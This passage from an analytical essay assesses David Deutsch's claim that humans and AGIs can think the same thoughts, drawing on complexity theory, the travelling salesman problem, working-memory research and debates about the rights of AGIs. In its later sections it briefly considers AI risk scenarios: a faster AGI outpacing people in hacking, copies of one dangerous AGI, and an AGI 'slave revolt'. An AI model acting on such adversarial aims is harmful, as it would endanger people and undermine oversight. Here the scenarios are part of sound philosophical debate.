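The same-range claim allows for this because it concerns what people could do with unlimited time, and with unlimited time even a blind search would eventually reach the right idea. But the searcher also has to recognize it. Someone trying combinations on a lock knows which one is right because the lock opens. Nothing similar happens when someone writes down a good explanation, so a person who can't understand it will pass over it. Finding an explanation, in the sense that matters here, therefore depends on being able to grasp it.

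People often grasp ideas they could never have found themselves. Students learn calculus in a year or two, although mathematicians took many centuries to develop it. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess also got better at using plans they hadn't thought of. An idea would refute the same-range claim if an AGI understood it but people failed to grasp it, even after the AGI had tried every way of teaching them and they had as much time and memory as they could use.

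### Adults who can't read well

If people are universal explainers, presumably every healthy person is one. Patel doubted this. He said about 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey. By his description, people at that level cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked Deutsch whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing.

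Deutsch replied that brain damage can leave someone unable to do a task, but that if as many as 24 per cent of people can't do it, the cause is "definitely" software. He said that someone who grew up thinking in terms of pride, manliness and fear would have to learn much of a new culture before they could understand quantum computers. Patel found it mysterious that people would choose low pay and poor test results if they were capable of better. Deutsch answered that a culture builds its jobs around the abilities of its educated members. He gave the example of a company with 5,000 doors, which could label each one in a different language but uses a single language that its staff can read.

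His inference from the size of the group is weak, because short-sightedness is also very common and is a matter of hardware. But Patel's figure, even if it is right, describes what people can do now, not what they could learn. Someone who reads well only in Spanish would also score low on an English reading test. Better evidence against universality would be healthy adults who wanted to learn and had good teaching and plenty of time, but still stopped improving at a point others get past.

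Deutsch said that wanting to learn isn't enough, because a person's existing software also has to be "conceptually ready". His answer therefore works only if some series of lessons always leads from the ideas a person has to the ideas they need. The same-range claim requires such a series for everyone, including physicists who want to understand an AGI.

### Twins and IQ

Patel next cited identical twins raised in different families. He said their IQ scores correlate at 0.8, about the same as one person's scores on different days, and that skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3. He named no study for either figure. He thought inherited differences in hardware explained these results well.

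Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that researchers can control for only a few of the possible causes. For example, IQ might depend on how adults treat a child between three and a half and four and a half. Parents might unknowingly respond to some aspect of the child's appearance, which identical twins would share. Patel objected that this trait would have to influence parents in different families, often in different countries, without any researcher having identified it.

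This is a bad explanation by Deutsch's own standard, because an unidentified cause could account for any correlation. It would be better if someone identified the trait and showed that unrelated children who shared it also had similar IQs.

He doesn't need the explanation, because a correlation reflects how people compare with one another. If everyone's IQ score rose by 30 points, the correlation between twins would still be 0.8, so it doesn't measure a limit on what anyone can learn. A correlation of 0.3 for skull size would account for only 9 per cent (0.3²) of the variation in scores. Genes might also make some people think faster and remember more while leaving everyone universal, like computers of different speeds. The twin results would count against universality only if they showed that people with certain genes could never learn some concept that others could, and an IQ score doesn't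 measure that.

### A cat at a door

Patel's last example was a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle to open the door, although it has never seen another cat do so. He said this looks like making a conjecture and testing it. He suggested that if cats have a limited form of creativity, human creativity might also be limited, but with a higher limit.

Deutsch attributed the cat's behaviour to an inborn program. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest has never seen that exact arrangement of trees, but its genes contain a sophisticated program that turns whatever it sees into suitable movements. He doesn't call this creative, because the same program would make another wolf do the same thing in the same circumstances. He also said a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no concept of making things temporarily worse to get free. He said no animal can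 tell a scary story about a wolf, even though that takes much less sophisticated programming than running from one.

His account suggests that cats in the same circumstances should behave alike. If only one cat in a hundred opened the door, an inborn program would be a less convincing explanation. But that cat might have hit the handle by accident and then repeated what worked, which wouldn't take much creativity either. Patel's anecdote isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

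Studying animals can't settle whether an AGI could understand something that we can't. Even if cats are slightly creative, people could still be universal, just as the fact that an adding machine can do some arithmetic doesn't mean that any machine has a greater range than a universal computer. And people might still have limits even if cats aren't creative at all.

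## Whether speed and memory are only differences of degree

Premise 6 combines a prediction, that technology can extend human speed and memory as far as any AGI's, with a judgement, that differences in speed and memory are therefore only differences of degree. The judgement looks doubtful if one mind can finish in an afternoon a task that would take another billions of years.

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Aaronson says the gaps the field deals with are usually so vast that we have to treat them as differences in kind. One of his examples is the gap between writing down a thousand-digit number, which takes a few minutes, and counting up to it.

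### How work grows with the size of a problem

Complexity theorists describe the size of a problem by a number n, such as the number of cities on a map, and ask how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with n. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ.

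Theorists call polynomial methods efficient and exponential ones inefficient. This is a rule of thumb, since a method that took 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one that took n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But Aaronson says the rule has usually matched experience.

Suppose a computer has an hour for each of several tasks, and the largest input it can handle in each is size 50. The table shows the largest input a computer a million times faster could handle in the same hour. The last row uses n!, which is 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n, the number of ways to order n things.

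| Steps required | Original computer | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| n | 50 | 50,000,000 |
| n² | 50 | 50,000 |
| n³ | 50 | 5,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | about 70 |
| n! | 50 | 53 |

The fourth row gains only 20 because 2²⁰ is about a million, and it would gain 20 from any starting point.

A mind a million times faster than ours would therefore be far ahead of us at some tasks and barely ahead at others. The work of reading grows in proportion to the length of the text, so someone who reads a book a week would need about 19,000 years to read what the faster mind reads in one week. But the faster mind would be almost as helpless as we are at opening a lock with 1,000 switches.

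Machines can solve more problems when they have more time, as Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 with the time hierarchy theorem. For almost any time limit f(n), there is a yes-or-no problem that some Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to f(n) × log f(n), but that none can solve in time that grows more slowly than f(n). For example, some problems can be solved in n² steps but not in n.

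The proof adds a time limit to the argument about the halting problem. A machine D takes the description of another machine M, runs M on that description and stops after f(n) steps. If M has produced an answer by then, D outputs the opposite. D's output therefore differs at least once from that of every machine that finishes well within the limit, so none of them can solve the problem that D solves. D itself needs slightly longer than f(n) because it has to emulate M and count the steps. The space hierarchy theorem does the same for memory by limiting the number of tape cells. For memory, a limit that grows even slightly faster allows machines to solve more problems.

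These theorems compare limits that grow at different rates, not machines that differ by a fixed factor, so they threaten premise 6 less than they seem to. A Turing machine can cut the steps of a long computation by almost any fixed factor if it uses more symbols, so that one cell holds what used to fill many. An AGI that was a million times faster than people but used the same methods would therefore be in the same class as us. The theorems would separate us only if the AGI's speed or memory kept growing relative to ours, which augmentation is supposed to prevent. A factor of a million still matters a great deal to anyone with a fixed lifespan.

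### A route through 60 cities

The travelling salesman problem, which Deutsch mentioned to Patel as an example of how speed limits us, is an even better example of how method can matter far more than speed.

Take 60 cities and a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers. The starting point and direction make no difference, so there are

59! ÷ 2 ≈ 7 × 10⁷⁹

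routes. At one step per route, checking them all would take about 2 × 10⁵⁴ years. A computer a million times faster would still need 2 × 10⁴⁸ years.

Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a much better method in 1962. It relies on an observation that Dallant and Kozma (2026) explain in *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems*. Any opening stretch of the shortest tour must visit its cities in the best order, because a better order would shorten the whole tour.

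Suppose a tour starts at A, visits B and C in some order and then goes to D. If A–B–C–D is shorter than A–C–B–D, the shortest tour can't begin A–C–B–D, so we can rule out all 7 × 10⁷⁴ tours that do. The method works up from small groups of cities to larger ones. For each group that includes A, and each possible last city, it stores the length of the shortest path that starts at A, visits the whole group and ends at that city. To find a new length, it only has to try each possible second-to-last city and use a length it has already stored.

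This takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps, or

60² × 2⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10²¹

for 60 cities. The same computer would finish in about 70 minutes.

However, the method has to store up to n × 2ⁿ values, which is about 7 × 10¹⁹ here. At eight bytes each, they would fill nearly 28 million 20-terabyte drives. Dallant and Kozma say that exponential memory is generally an even greater practical obstacle than exponential time. A 1987 method by Yuri Gurevich and Saharon Shelah needs very little memory, but it takes at least 4⁶⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps, which would take about 42 billion years.

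A standard mixture of the two methods needs about 2³⁰ stored values, or a billion, and about 2⁹⁰ steps, which would take 39 years. With the same memory, Dallant and Kozma reduced the steps to less than 2.53ⁿ, which would take about 16 days. These figures leave out slower-growing factors, which might be large for 60 cities. In its simplest form, their algorithm repeatedly guesses which half of the cities the tour mostly visits first. A correct guess rules out most of the groups that the 1962 method would have to consider.

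Three months later, *Optimal chain density, entropy, and space-time tradeoffs for the TSP* (Andoni, Dallant and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best product of time and memory again and proved that this general approach has almost no room for further improvement. The authors disclose that ChatGPT 5.5 helped them obtain these results and affected every technical section of the paper, where anyone can now read the method.

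All these methods still take exponential time. *TSP Escapes the O(2ⁿn²) Curse* (Stoian, 2024) slightly reduced the running time of the 1962 method, the first such improvement in sixty years, but each extra city still doubles the work. Quantum computers would help more. *Quantum Space-Time Tradeoffs for TSP and Hypercube Path via Extremal Set Systems* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm that takes about 1.728ⁿ steps, so each extra city multiplies the work by about 1.7.

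Nobody has proved that a polynomial method is impossible. One exists if and only if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check also has an efficient method for finding them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that many people regard the conjecture that P ≠ NP as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. In a 1956 letter quoted by Aaronson, Gödel told John von Neumann that a fast enough method for finding proofs would let machines replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms. An AGI that found such a method would gain more from it than from any increase in speed, but it could also explain the method to us.

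Real maps are also often much easier than the worst case. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest.

The gains from better algorithms support the claim that human and artificial minds can think the same thoughts, because an algorithm is an idea and people can learn ideas. A 1962 method for the travelling salesman problem reduced the time needed to find the shortest route through 60 cities from 10⁵⁴ years to 70 minutes, an improvement no faster machine could have achieved. But somebody has to find the algorithm first, and a mind that thinks a million times faster might find many that we haven't.

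It can also be hard to share the reasons for believing an answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a jigsaw, which may take a long time to solve but can be checked at a glance. A shortest route is harder to check. If an AGI gave us a route through 60 cities, we could add up the distances in a few minutes, but we might have no quick way to confirm that no other route was shorter.

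### What people can hold in mind

Working memory is the small store of things that a person can keep in mind and use at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that it holds about seven items. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four when people can't rehearse or group the items.

An item can contain a lot, however. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and colleagues described a student, S.F., who practised repeating strings of random digits. He began with about seven and reached 79 after some 230 hours of practice. He was a runner, so he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast time for a mile. He had learned a code that packed more digits into each item. His working memory hadn't grown, since he could still manage only about six letters.

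Paper can replace working memory in any computation that breaks down into small steps, as it does for Turing's clerk, but it is less useful for noticing that two facts are connected, because you usually have to think about both at once. A million notes contain about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and considering them all at one pair a second would take about 16,000 years. A mind a million times faster would need about six days. An index helps mainly with connections that somebody already thought to look for.

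An AGI with a very large working memory might also see how every part of a long argument fits together, while a person could only check one step after another. Chunking lets people do the same if the argument divides into parts that make sense separately, but some arguments may not. If the obstacle is only the number of items to hold in mind, though, a larger working memory would remove it, and premise 6 allows that kind of difference.

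### Ten bits a second

People also take in and express information slowly. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour has a throughput of about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather about a billion.

A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English text carries about one bit per character, because the earlier letters make the next one fairly easy to guess, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Memorizing cards gives a similar rate. The fastest competitors memorize a shuffled pack in just under 13 seconds. A pack has 52! possible orders, so specifying one takes about 226 bits, and the competitors take in 17 or 18 bits a second.

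At 10 bits a second, a person who never slept would take in about 4 gigabytes in a hundred years. Computers can copy that much in seconds. If a person had to learn 10¹³ bits of background before understanding an AGI's idea, the learning would take about 32,000 years.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the estimate of 10 bits a second leaves out the fast, unconscious processing that controls the body. A person walking over rough ground, for example, constantly adjusts dozens of muscles. This is a good objection to the estimate as a measure of everything the brain does, but it matters less here because people learn explanations by reading, listening and thinking deliberately.

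The estimate also doesn't measure how much thinking goes into each choice. A chess player who spends twenty minutes choosing one of 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.004 bits a second, and may be thinking hard the whole time. So although information gets in and out of people slowly, the estimate doesn't show how much they can do with the information they have.

### Weaker classes of machine

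The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that such differences put people in a different class from superintelligent AI. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, compares people with the weaker machines in a standard hierarchy:

| Machine | Memory | Example of a task it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | A fixed number of states | Check whether a string has an even number of 1s |
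| Pushdown automaton | An unlimited stack, with access only to the top | Check whether brackets match, however deeply nested |
| Linear-bounded automaton | A tape proportional to the length of the input | Check for some number of a's, then as many b's, then as many c's |
| Turing machine | An unlimited tape | Run any program |

Each machine can do tasks that the ones above it can't. A finite automaton, for example, can't check whether brackets match if there is no limit on how deeply they are nested, because it can count only so many open brackets. Yampolskiy thinks people will likewise fail to understand some of a superintelligence's explanations. He says people can hold only seven items in short-term memory, so a machine that could remember a trillion would seem to us to have infinite memory.

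The hierarchy supports Deutsch. Its machines differ in how much memory they have and how freely they can use it, and a finite automaton with an unlimited tape is a Turing machine. People can likewise extend their memory with paper. A machine that remembers a trillion items and can't add more is a finite automaton, so it will also lose count eventually. Yampolskiy also compares the machine's memory with the smallest part of ours, ignoring long-term memory and notebooks. He concedes that people and superintelligent machines are in the same class in theory, "given infinite time", so his conclusion is only about what people will manage in practice.

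He also cites an argument from his earlier work that a human mind has only finitely many states, so it can never fully understand a mind with many more. But understanding something doesn't require a separate mental state for each of its states. For example, the number on the adding machine's tape can have any length, so the machine can be in infinitely many situations, yet six rules cover all of them.

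Yampolskiy's argument is stronger for systems with no short description. He imagines an AI that approves or rejects a mortgage by weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. It could report all hundred facts and every weight in its network, but that wouldn't be very useful to anyone. It could instead mention only the one or two most important facts, but the others might have changed the decision. He argues that some decisions can't be compressed into an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible.

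But he accepts that another AI would face the same problem, and that a system might not understand how it makes its own decisions. In such cases the machine doesn't have an understanding that people lack. To refute the claim that human and artificial minds can think the same thoughts, he would need an example of a decision that some AGI understands and no human could.

### A faster dog

In his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. It presumably wouldn't, and Vinge used the example to suggest that a superhuman mind could be much more than a fast human one.

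Deutsch can agree about the dog, because he thinks that dogs lack the program for creating explanations and so can't create them at any speed. The example shows that speed doesn't help a mind without the right program, but it doesn't show that ours is missing anything. Humans did reach new insights over a thousand years, although their brains hardly changed, but they could correct one another. One person who thought alone for that long might just keep returning to the same ideas.

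Much of what people have learned came from experiments, and faster thinking doesn't speed those up. Deutsch made this point to Pinker in the conversation that Walker published, and Pinker gave the example of clinical trials. If a project requires two years of thinking and eight years of trials, a mind a million times faster would still need eight years for the trials.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms in *Superintelligence* (2014). Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing group. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

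Only quality superintelligence directly challenges the same-range claim, and some differences in quality are differences in method. A computer that uses the 1962 method for the travelling salesman problem is much better at it than an identical computer that tries every route, but anyone can copy the better program to the second computer. Bostrom also has in mind abilities that depend on how a brain is built. Some otherwise intelligent people lack a particular mental ability, so there may be other abilities that every human lacks.

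Someone who lacks an ability can sometimes get the same result another way. People who can't recognize faces, for example, often identify their friends by voice, hair or the way they walk, though usually more slowly. If every missing ability can be replaced like this, differences in quality reduce to differences in speed, memory and learned methods. Nobody has shown that every ability can be replaced, and for abilities that produce understanding, whether they can be is the same question as the one about universal explainers.

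Bostrom thinks any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so they could all achieve the same things indirectly. He adds that the same is true of present-day humans if they can build any kind of superintelligence. This resembles Deutsch's view but is weaker, because people who built a machine with new thoughts wouldn't necessarily have those thoughts themselves.

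### Copying and merging

An AGI could copy itself. Educating a person takes about twenty years, but a computer could copy a trained program of 10¹³ bits in about 17 minutes over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second. A thousand copies could then each work on a different problem.

In principle, this advantage reduces to speed and memory. A single machine that is a thousand times faster, with a thousand times the memory, can do the work of all the copies by switching between them. The copies can't always match the faster machine, because some work can't be divided among them. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest set a puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings, each starting from the result of the one before. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years. As far as anyone knows, a million computers couldn't have done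 those squarings any sooner.

Copies do have one advantage that extra speed alone wouldn't give a person. If two copies solve the same problem separately, each can check the other's work without having seen it first. A fast thinker who works through a problem twice still remembers the first answer. To get the same benefit, they would have to set that memory aside and restore it later.

Merging raises a similar issue. Suppose one copy spends a year learning Mandarin while another learns the cello, and they then combine what they have learned. A person with enough time could learn both, but the merged mind would remember two versions of the same year and would have gained the second skill without practising it.

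Both examples depend on reading, copying and rewriting a memory directly. People can do this with a notebook but not with their own brains. So "speed and memory" has to include control over memory as well as its size, and augmentation would have to provide both.

### Adding hardware to a brain

Deutsch's reply to all of these worries is augmentation. He mentioned to Patel both using a faster computer and using its technology to speed up our own thinking. These are different proposals, and using the computer as a tool does little to answer the worries.

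Suppose a line of thought takes ten hours, and a computer could take over nine of them. If the person still does the remaining hour at normal speed, the whole thing takes at least an hour, however fast the computer is. In general, if a computer speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

By Amdahl's law, if new hardware did 90% of a person's thinking a million times faster and their neurons did the rest at the usual speed, the person would think just under 10 times faster overall. To think a million times faster, they could leave at most a millionth of the work to their neurons, so almost all their thinking would have to take place in the new hardware.

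Implants have the same problem. Zheng and Meister doubt that connecting a brain directly to a computer would make people much faster, because they think the limit is the brain's own pace of thought, not the fingers or the voice. Deutsch himself told Pinker that input and output don't "universalise" as computation does, so computers will always need specialized hardware for them. The connection between a brain and its added memory would be such hardware, and someone would have to work out how to translate between the two.

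There is some evidence that brains can use unfamiliar hardware. Many people with a new cochlear implant hear only strange noises at first, then learn over several months to understand speech. In 2023 researchers at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with paralysis at 62 words a minute. These devices show that signals can pass between brains and electronics, but they restore hearing or speech and don't extend thinking. An added memory would be little better than a notebook unless its contents came to mind when they were relevant, as ordinary memories do.

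The more radical option is to replace the brain's neurons with faster parts. If computationalism is true, a person whose neurons had all been replaced with suitable chips would still have the same thoughts, and running the chips a million times faster would make the person think them a million times faster. Nobody knows how to do this, but it would avoid the bottleneck, and the result would have a good claim to be the same person as before.

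Adding memory makes this claim less secure. Extra memory changes a mind only if new connections use it, and enough new connections could outweigh everything that was there originally. Whether the result is still the same person depends on how the memory is filled. If it starts empty and the person fills it by learning, the process is much like growing up, which also changes people enormously.

Adding memory that already contains an AGI's ideas is a different case. Deutsch said that transferring a human mind into an ape's brain would be immoral because it would create a person inside deficient hardware. He didn't describe it as a way for the ape to understand quantum mechanics. By the same reasoning, loading an AGI's program into a human brain might create an AGI there without giving the original person any new thoughts. The same-range claim would then be true in a sense that also covers the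 ape and, given enough memory, the chip in Deutsch's washing machine. For the claim to be about people, the person has to do the learning, though augmentation can supply the time and memory.

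## What the claim implies about superhuman minds and the standing of artificial ones

Deutsch draws three conclusions from the claim that humans and AGIs can think the same thoughts. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he says that there can be no superhuman minds. In a talk recorded as *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), he says that AGIs are people and that trying to shackle an AGI's thinking is slavery.

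Each conclusion needs a premise beyond the same-range claim. Ruling out superhuman minds requires assuming that range is the only important difference between minds. The conclusion that AGIs are people assumes that the ability to create explanations is enough to make something a person. The conclusion that shackling an AGI is slavery assumes that nobody can shape what an AGI wants without enslaving it.

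### Equal range and unequal power

Deutsch was answering Vinge's prediction that superhuman minds would end the human era. He wrote that people are already universal explainers, so the future can bring only more automation, which will let the existing kind of human thinking happen faster and with more working memory. He concluded that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal".

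Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objected to the phrase "every important sense" in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016). He defended the objection in *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (Häggström, 2022), in reply to an anonymous reader of his blog. He grants for the sake of argument that human intelligence has universal reach, but argues that people still have many shortcomings here and now. The theory therefore doesn't rule out robots that exterminate humanity, and a gap in military power would surely be important. He adds that Deutsch's reasoning would imply that he couldn't lose at chess to the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, because he is a universal explainer too.

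The reader replied that Deutsch never argued that robots couldn't wipe us out. That is fair, but the objection to "every important sense" doesn't depend on whether he did. Häggström can presumably think any chess thought that Carlsen can, and with unlimited time he might find all of Carlsen's moves. He would still lose a real game, because his time is limited and Carlsen knows far more about chess.

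The reader had also quoted another follower of Deutsch's ideas, who wrote, as reassurance, that an AGI with a thousand times the computing power of a brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people. But if all that power went into speed, the AGI would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. If an opponent took a minute to reply, the AGI would have the equivalent of nearly 17 hours to prepare.

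Experiments would reduce a faster mind's lead over people but not remove it. If a project needed two years of thinking and eight years of trials, people would finish in ten years, and a mind that thought a thousand times faster would finish in eight years and a day. It would get the patent and could start the next project while people were still working on this one. The lead would be much larger where most of the work is thinking, as in mathematics or breaking into computer networks. Being able to think the same thoughts would guarantee only that people could eventually understand how the faster mind had beaten them.

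### Deutsch on speed, copies and risk

In a conversation with the technology executives Joel Hellermark and Gustav Söderström on Sana's podcast *Strange Loop*, Deutsch agreed that a pure mathematician who thought ten times as fast would do ten times as much thinking. But he said that a fast AGI would just be an AGI with a fast computer, and that a human can have a fast computer too.

The person's neurons would still hold them back. Even if people could eventually move their thinking onto the same hardware, they would have to wait for someone to invent the connection, and that delay could decide a contest with an AGI that had started there.

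Hellermark also asked whether a billion intelligences of Deutsch's level would be a massive advantage for humanity. Deutsch thought that having two might be. He cited the law of comparative advantage, under which people gain from trade when their relative strengths differ, and said that an exact clone would compete with the original for the same job. He also expects copying to be rare. An AGI would own the computer it ran on. To copy itself, it would need a second computer, whose owner would have to give up all rights to it, much as a kidney donor can't ask for the kidney back.

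Comparative advantage explains why different people benefit from trading, but it doesn't imply that identical workers add nothing. Two identical surgeons can operate on twice as many patients as one. Copies of an AGI would also start to differ as soon as they worked on different problems. The argument about ownership is stronger, but it assumes a society that already treats AGIs as people. A government that regarded them as software could copy them as freely as any other program.

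In an interview that Audible (2026) dates to 12 February, the host describes Deutsch as believing that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans. In the conversation that Walker published, Deutsch explained that he holds this view partly because he thinks a slave revolt is the most plausible route to disaster. To avoid one, he would give AGIs the means to join society as people, and he would change the law, including education law, before the first AGI arrives. He also said societies are already very good at raising people safely, since at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger.

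If one person in 100 million were dangerous, there would be about 80 dangerous people among eight billion. At the same rate, a billion separately raised AGIs would include about ten dangerous ones, which the others could probably contain. But a billion copies of a single AGI would share its character, so there would be a one in 100 million chance that all of them were dangerous.

There is also little reason to expect the same rate in AGIs, because the human rate comes from children with human bodies and instincts, none of whom is a thousand times faster than their neighbours. Deutsch told Hellermark that there is no upper limit to the size of the errors universal explainers can make, and that many societies have destroyed themselves. If AGIs are like us in this respect, each could be as dangerous as a person with the same power, and some might have much more power than any person.

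### The capacity to explain and the capacity to feel

Pinker and Deutsch agree that shutting down ChatGPT isn't murder, but for different reasons. Pinker thinks ChatGPT is pretty creative but isn't ready to grant that it has experiences, while Deutsch doesn't think it is creative. For Pinker, moral standing depends on whether anyone is "actually being hurt". Deutsch bases it on the ability to create knowledge and expects feeling to come with that ability.

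The same-range claim directly concerns only the ability to explain. If it is true, an AGI and a person can understand the same laws, arguments and promises. That is a good reason to let AGIs make contracts, own property and have a say in the rules they must follow. The claim doesn't settle whether an AGI can suffer. The definition of an AGI doesn't settle that either, because Pinker could ask whether pain is a kind of thinking.

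Deutsch was more cautious about machine experience with Hellermark and Söderström than with Pinker. He said that until there is a theory of AGI, nobody will be able to tell whether consciousness and general intelligence are separate. But he would be very surprised if they were, because it would be too much of a coincidence for them to have evolved at the same time.

There is a coincidence to account for only if feeling and the ability to explain evolved at the same time. If a dog feels pain when someone steps on its paw, then feeling probably existed long before anyone could explain anything, and a being can feel without being able to explain. The reverse might also be possible, though nobody has found a clear example.

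Dogs also raise the question of what moral standing beings have if they aren't universal explainers. Deutsch's category of people is broad enough to include *Homo erectus* and Neanderthals, because he thinks they couldn't have made their tools without explanatory knowledge. Toddlers should count too, because in his view children can't receive knowledge directly. They have to guess what other people's words and actions mean, using the same creative process that adults use in science.

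However, the category of universal explainers leaves out dogs, and perhaps also people with severe dementia or brain damage. If only universal explainers mattered morally, hurting those left out would be wrong only because of its effects on someone else. Very few people would accept that. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the usual objection in 1789, when he wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

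Someone can accept the same-range claim without ignoring these beings, because the ability to create explanations may be sufficient for having rights without being necessary. This matters for machines too. If computationalism is true of experience, an accurate simulation of a mouse's brain could feel pain, even though it would be nowhere near an AGI. A law that protected only artificial universal explainers would not protect that simulation.

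### Whether an AGI could be creative and obedient

Pinker questioned whether a machine would mind being a slave. Following David Hume, he argued that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence. Slave owners' claim that their slaves were content was false, but Pinker asked why it couldn't be true of a machine whose makers had chosen its goals. Deutsch answered that such a machine wouldn't be general, because nothing can be both creative and obedient.

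He argued that nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require. Suppose someone in 1900 had built a machine to find ways of producing unlimited electricity, but had made it unable to think about uranium. It could never have invented nuclear power. Any other limit on its thoughts might rule out the solution to some other problem.

Pinker accepted that the machine would need unlimited access to knowledge, but asked why it would also need unlimited goals. Deutsch replied that a creative system has to choose between approaches, such as steam engines, electrochemistry and solar power. It needs values to make that choice, and it has to be able to change them, or it will get stuck once it has tried everything its original values allow.

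This is a good argument that an AGI must be able to change its intermediate goals, but it is less convincing about the AGI's ultimate goal. A researcher can abandon one approach after another for forty years and still want to cure malaria. Deutsch could say that a mind able to criticize any idea could also criticize its own purpose, and people do sometimes give up what they have devoted their lives to. But an AGI that could reject its purpose wouldn't necessarily do so.

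Häggström rejects the comparison with slavery. He argues that if giving an AGI our values enslaved it, then raising children to share our values would enslave them too. Everyone gets their goals from genes, upbringing and other influences they didn't choose, and he is happy to regard his own goals as his.

Teaching children values, which they can later reject, differs from installing something that stops them from ever questioning those values. Deutsch's word "shackle" fits the second case much better. It also fits an AGI that wants to leave and can't. "Slavery" is a less natural description when an AGI enjoys its work because its makers designed it to, although many people would think it wrong to design a person to enjoy serving their makers.

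### Whether language models explain anything

If AGIs have rights, we need to be able to recognize one. Deutsch told Hellermark and Söderström that language models help him write perhaps twice as fast. He said he hopes they will go further, but that this is almost the opposite of the direction that leads to AGI.

*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a follower of Deutsch, puts the case more strongly, claiming that language models "remix what exists in their training corpus" and never originate explanatory theories. It argues that Darwin and Einstein conjectured ideas that weren't in any data, rather than deriving evolution from measurements of beaks or calculating relativity from examples. The essay adds that if exposure to data could produce creativity, we would already know how to produce Einsteins.

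The essay gives no way to tell a remix from an original idea, so its main claim is hard to test. The point about Einsteins is weak, because we don't have a method for producing them from children either, yet some children become creative physicists.

The mathematics of 2026 makes it harder to defend the claim that AI models only remix existing work. If the proofs in OpenAI's October manuscripts or the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis are correct, and nobody had found them before, the models can't have copied them whole. The proofs could still be called remixes of known techniques, but so could Pappus's proof, which combined a triangle with a congruence rule that Euclid had already used. Almost every combination of known steps proves nothing, and much of a mathematician's skill lies in finding one that works. People therefore remix too, if the word means using familiar ingredients.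 If it means producing nothing new, then the 2026 proofs are counterexamples, provided they are correct and original.

Solving a problem is different from explaining something. A proof can establish that a theorem is true without showing why, as the computer's part of the four-colour proof did, and a formal check confirms only that each step follows. To find out whether a model had an explanation, one would have to test what else it could do with the idea, for example by dropping an assumption and asking which step fails, or by seeing whether the model uses the idea unprompted on a different problem.

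Deutsch would also point out that OpenAI chose the problems. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* describes his response to a test suggested by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in which a future model called GPT-8 solves quantum gravity and explains how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch said this would convince him. In his view, human thinking is primarily about "choosing motivations", while a language model turns prompts into output.

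This is too strict as a requirement. Doctoral students often get their problems from a supervisor, and nobody doubts that they are general intelligences. It may also be too easy to meet, because a language model can write a plausible story about why it chose a problem even if nothing in the story affected the choice. And it is hard to reconcile with Deutsch's answer when Hellermark asked what would be a sign of AGI. He said the sign would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, not anything in the machine. Perhaps he means we need the theory to build an AGI but could recognize one without it.

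A more direct test of the essay's claim would be to train a model only on texts written before 1905 and ask it what was wrong with the physics of the time. If it came up with special relativity, it would have done what the essay says language models can't, although people would argue about how much of the theory was already in the work of Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré. If it failed, that would show very little, because nearly every physicist alive in 1904 had failed too.

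### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that a brilliant success or a silly mistake is weak evidence about a machine's overall ability. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Any single score for intelligence would be arbitrary, because there are so many possible goals and environments and so many reasonable ways to weigh them.

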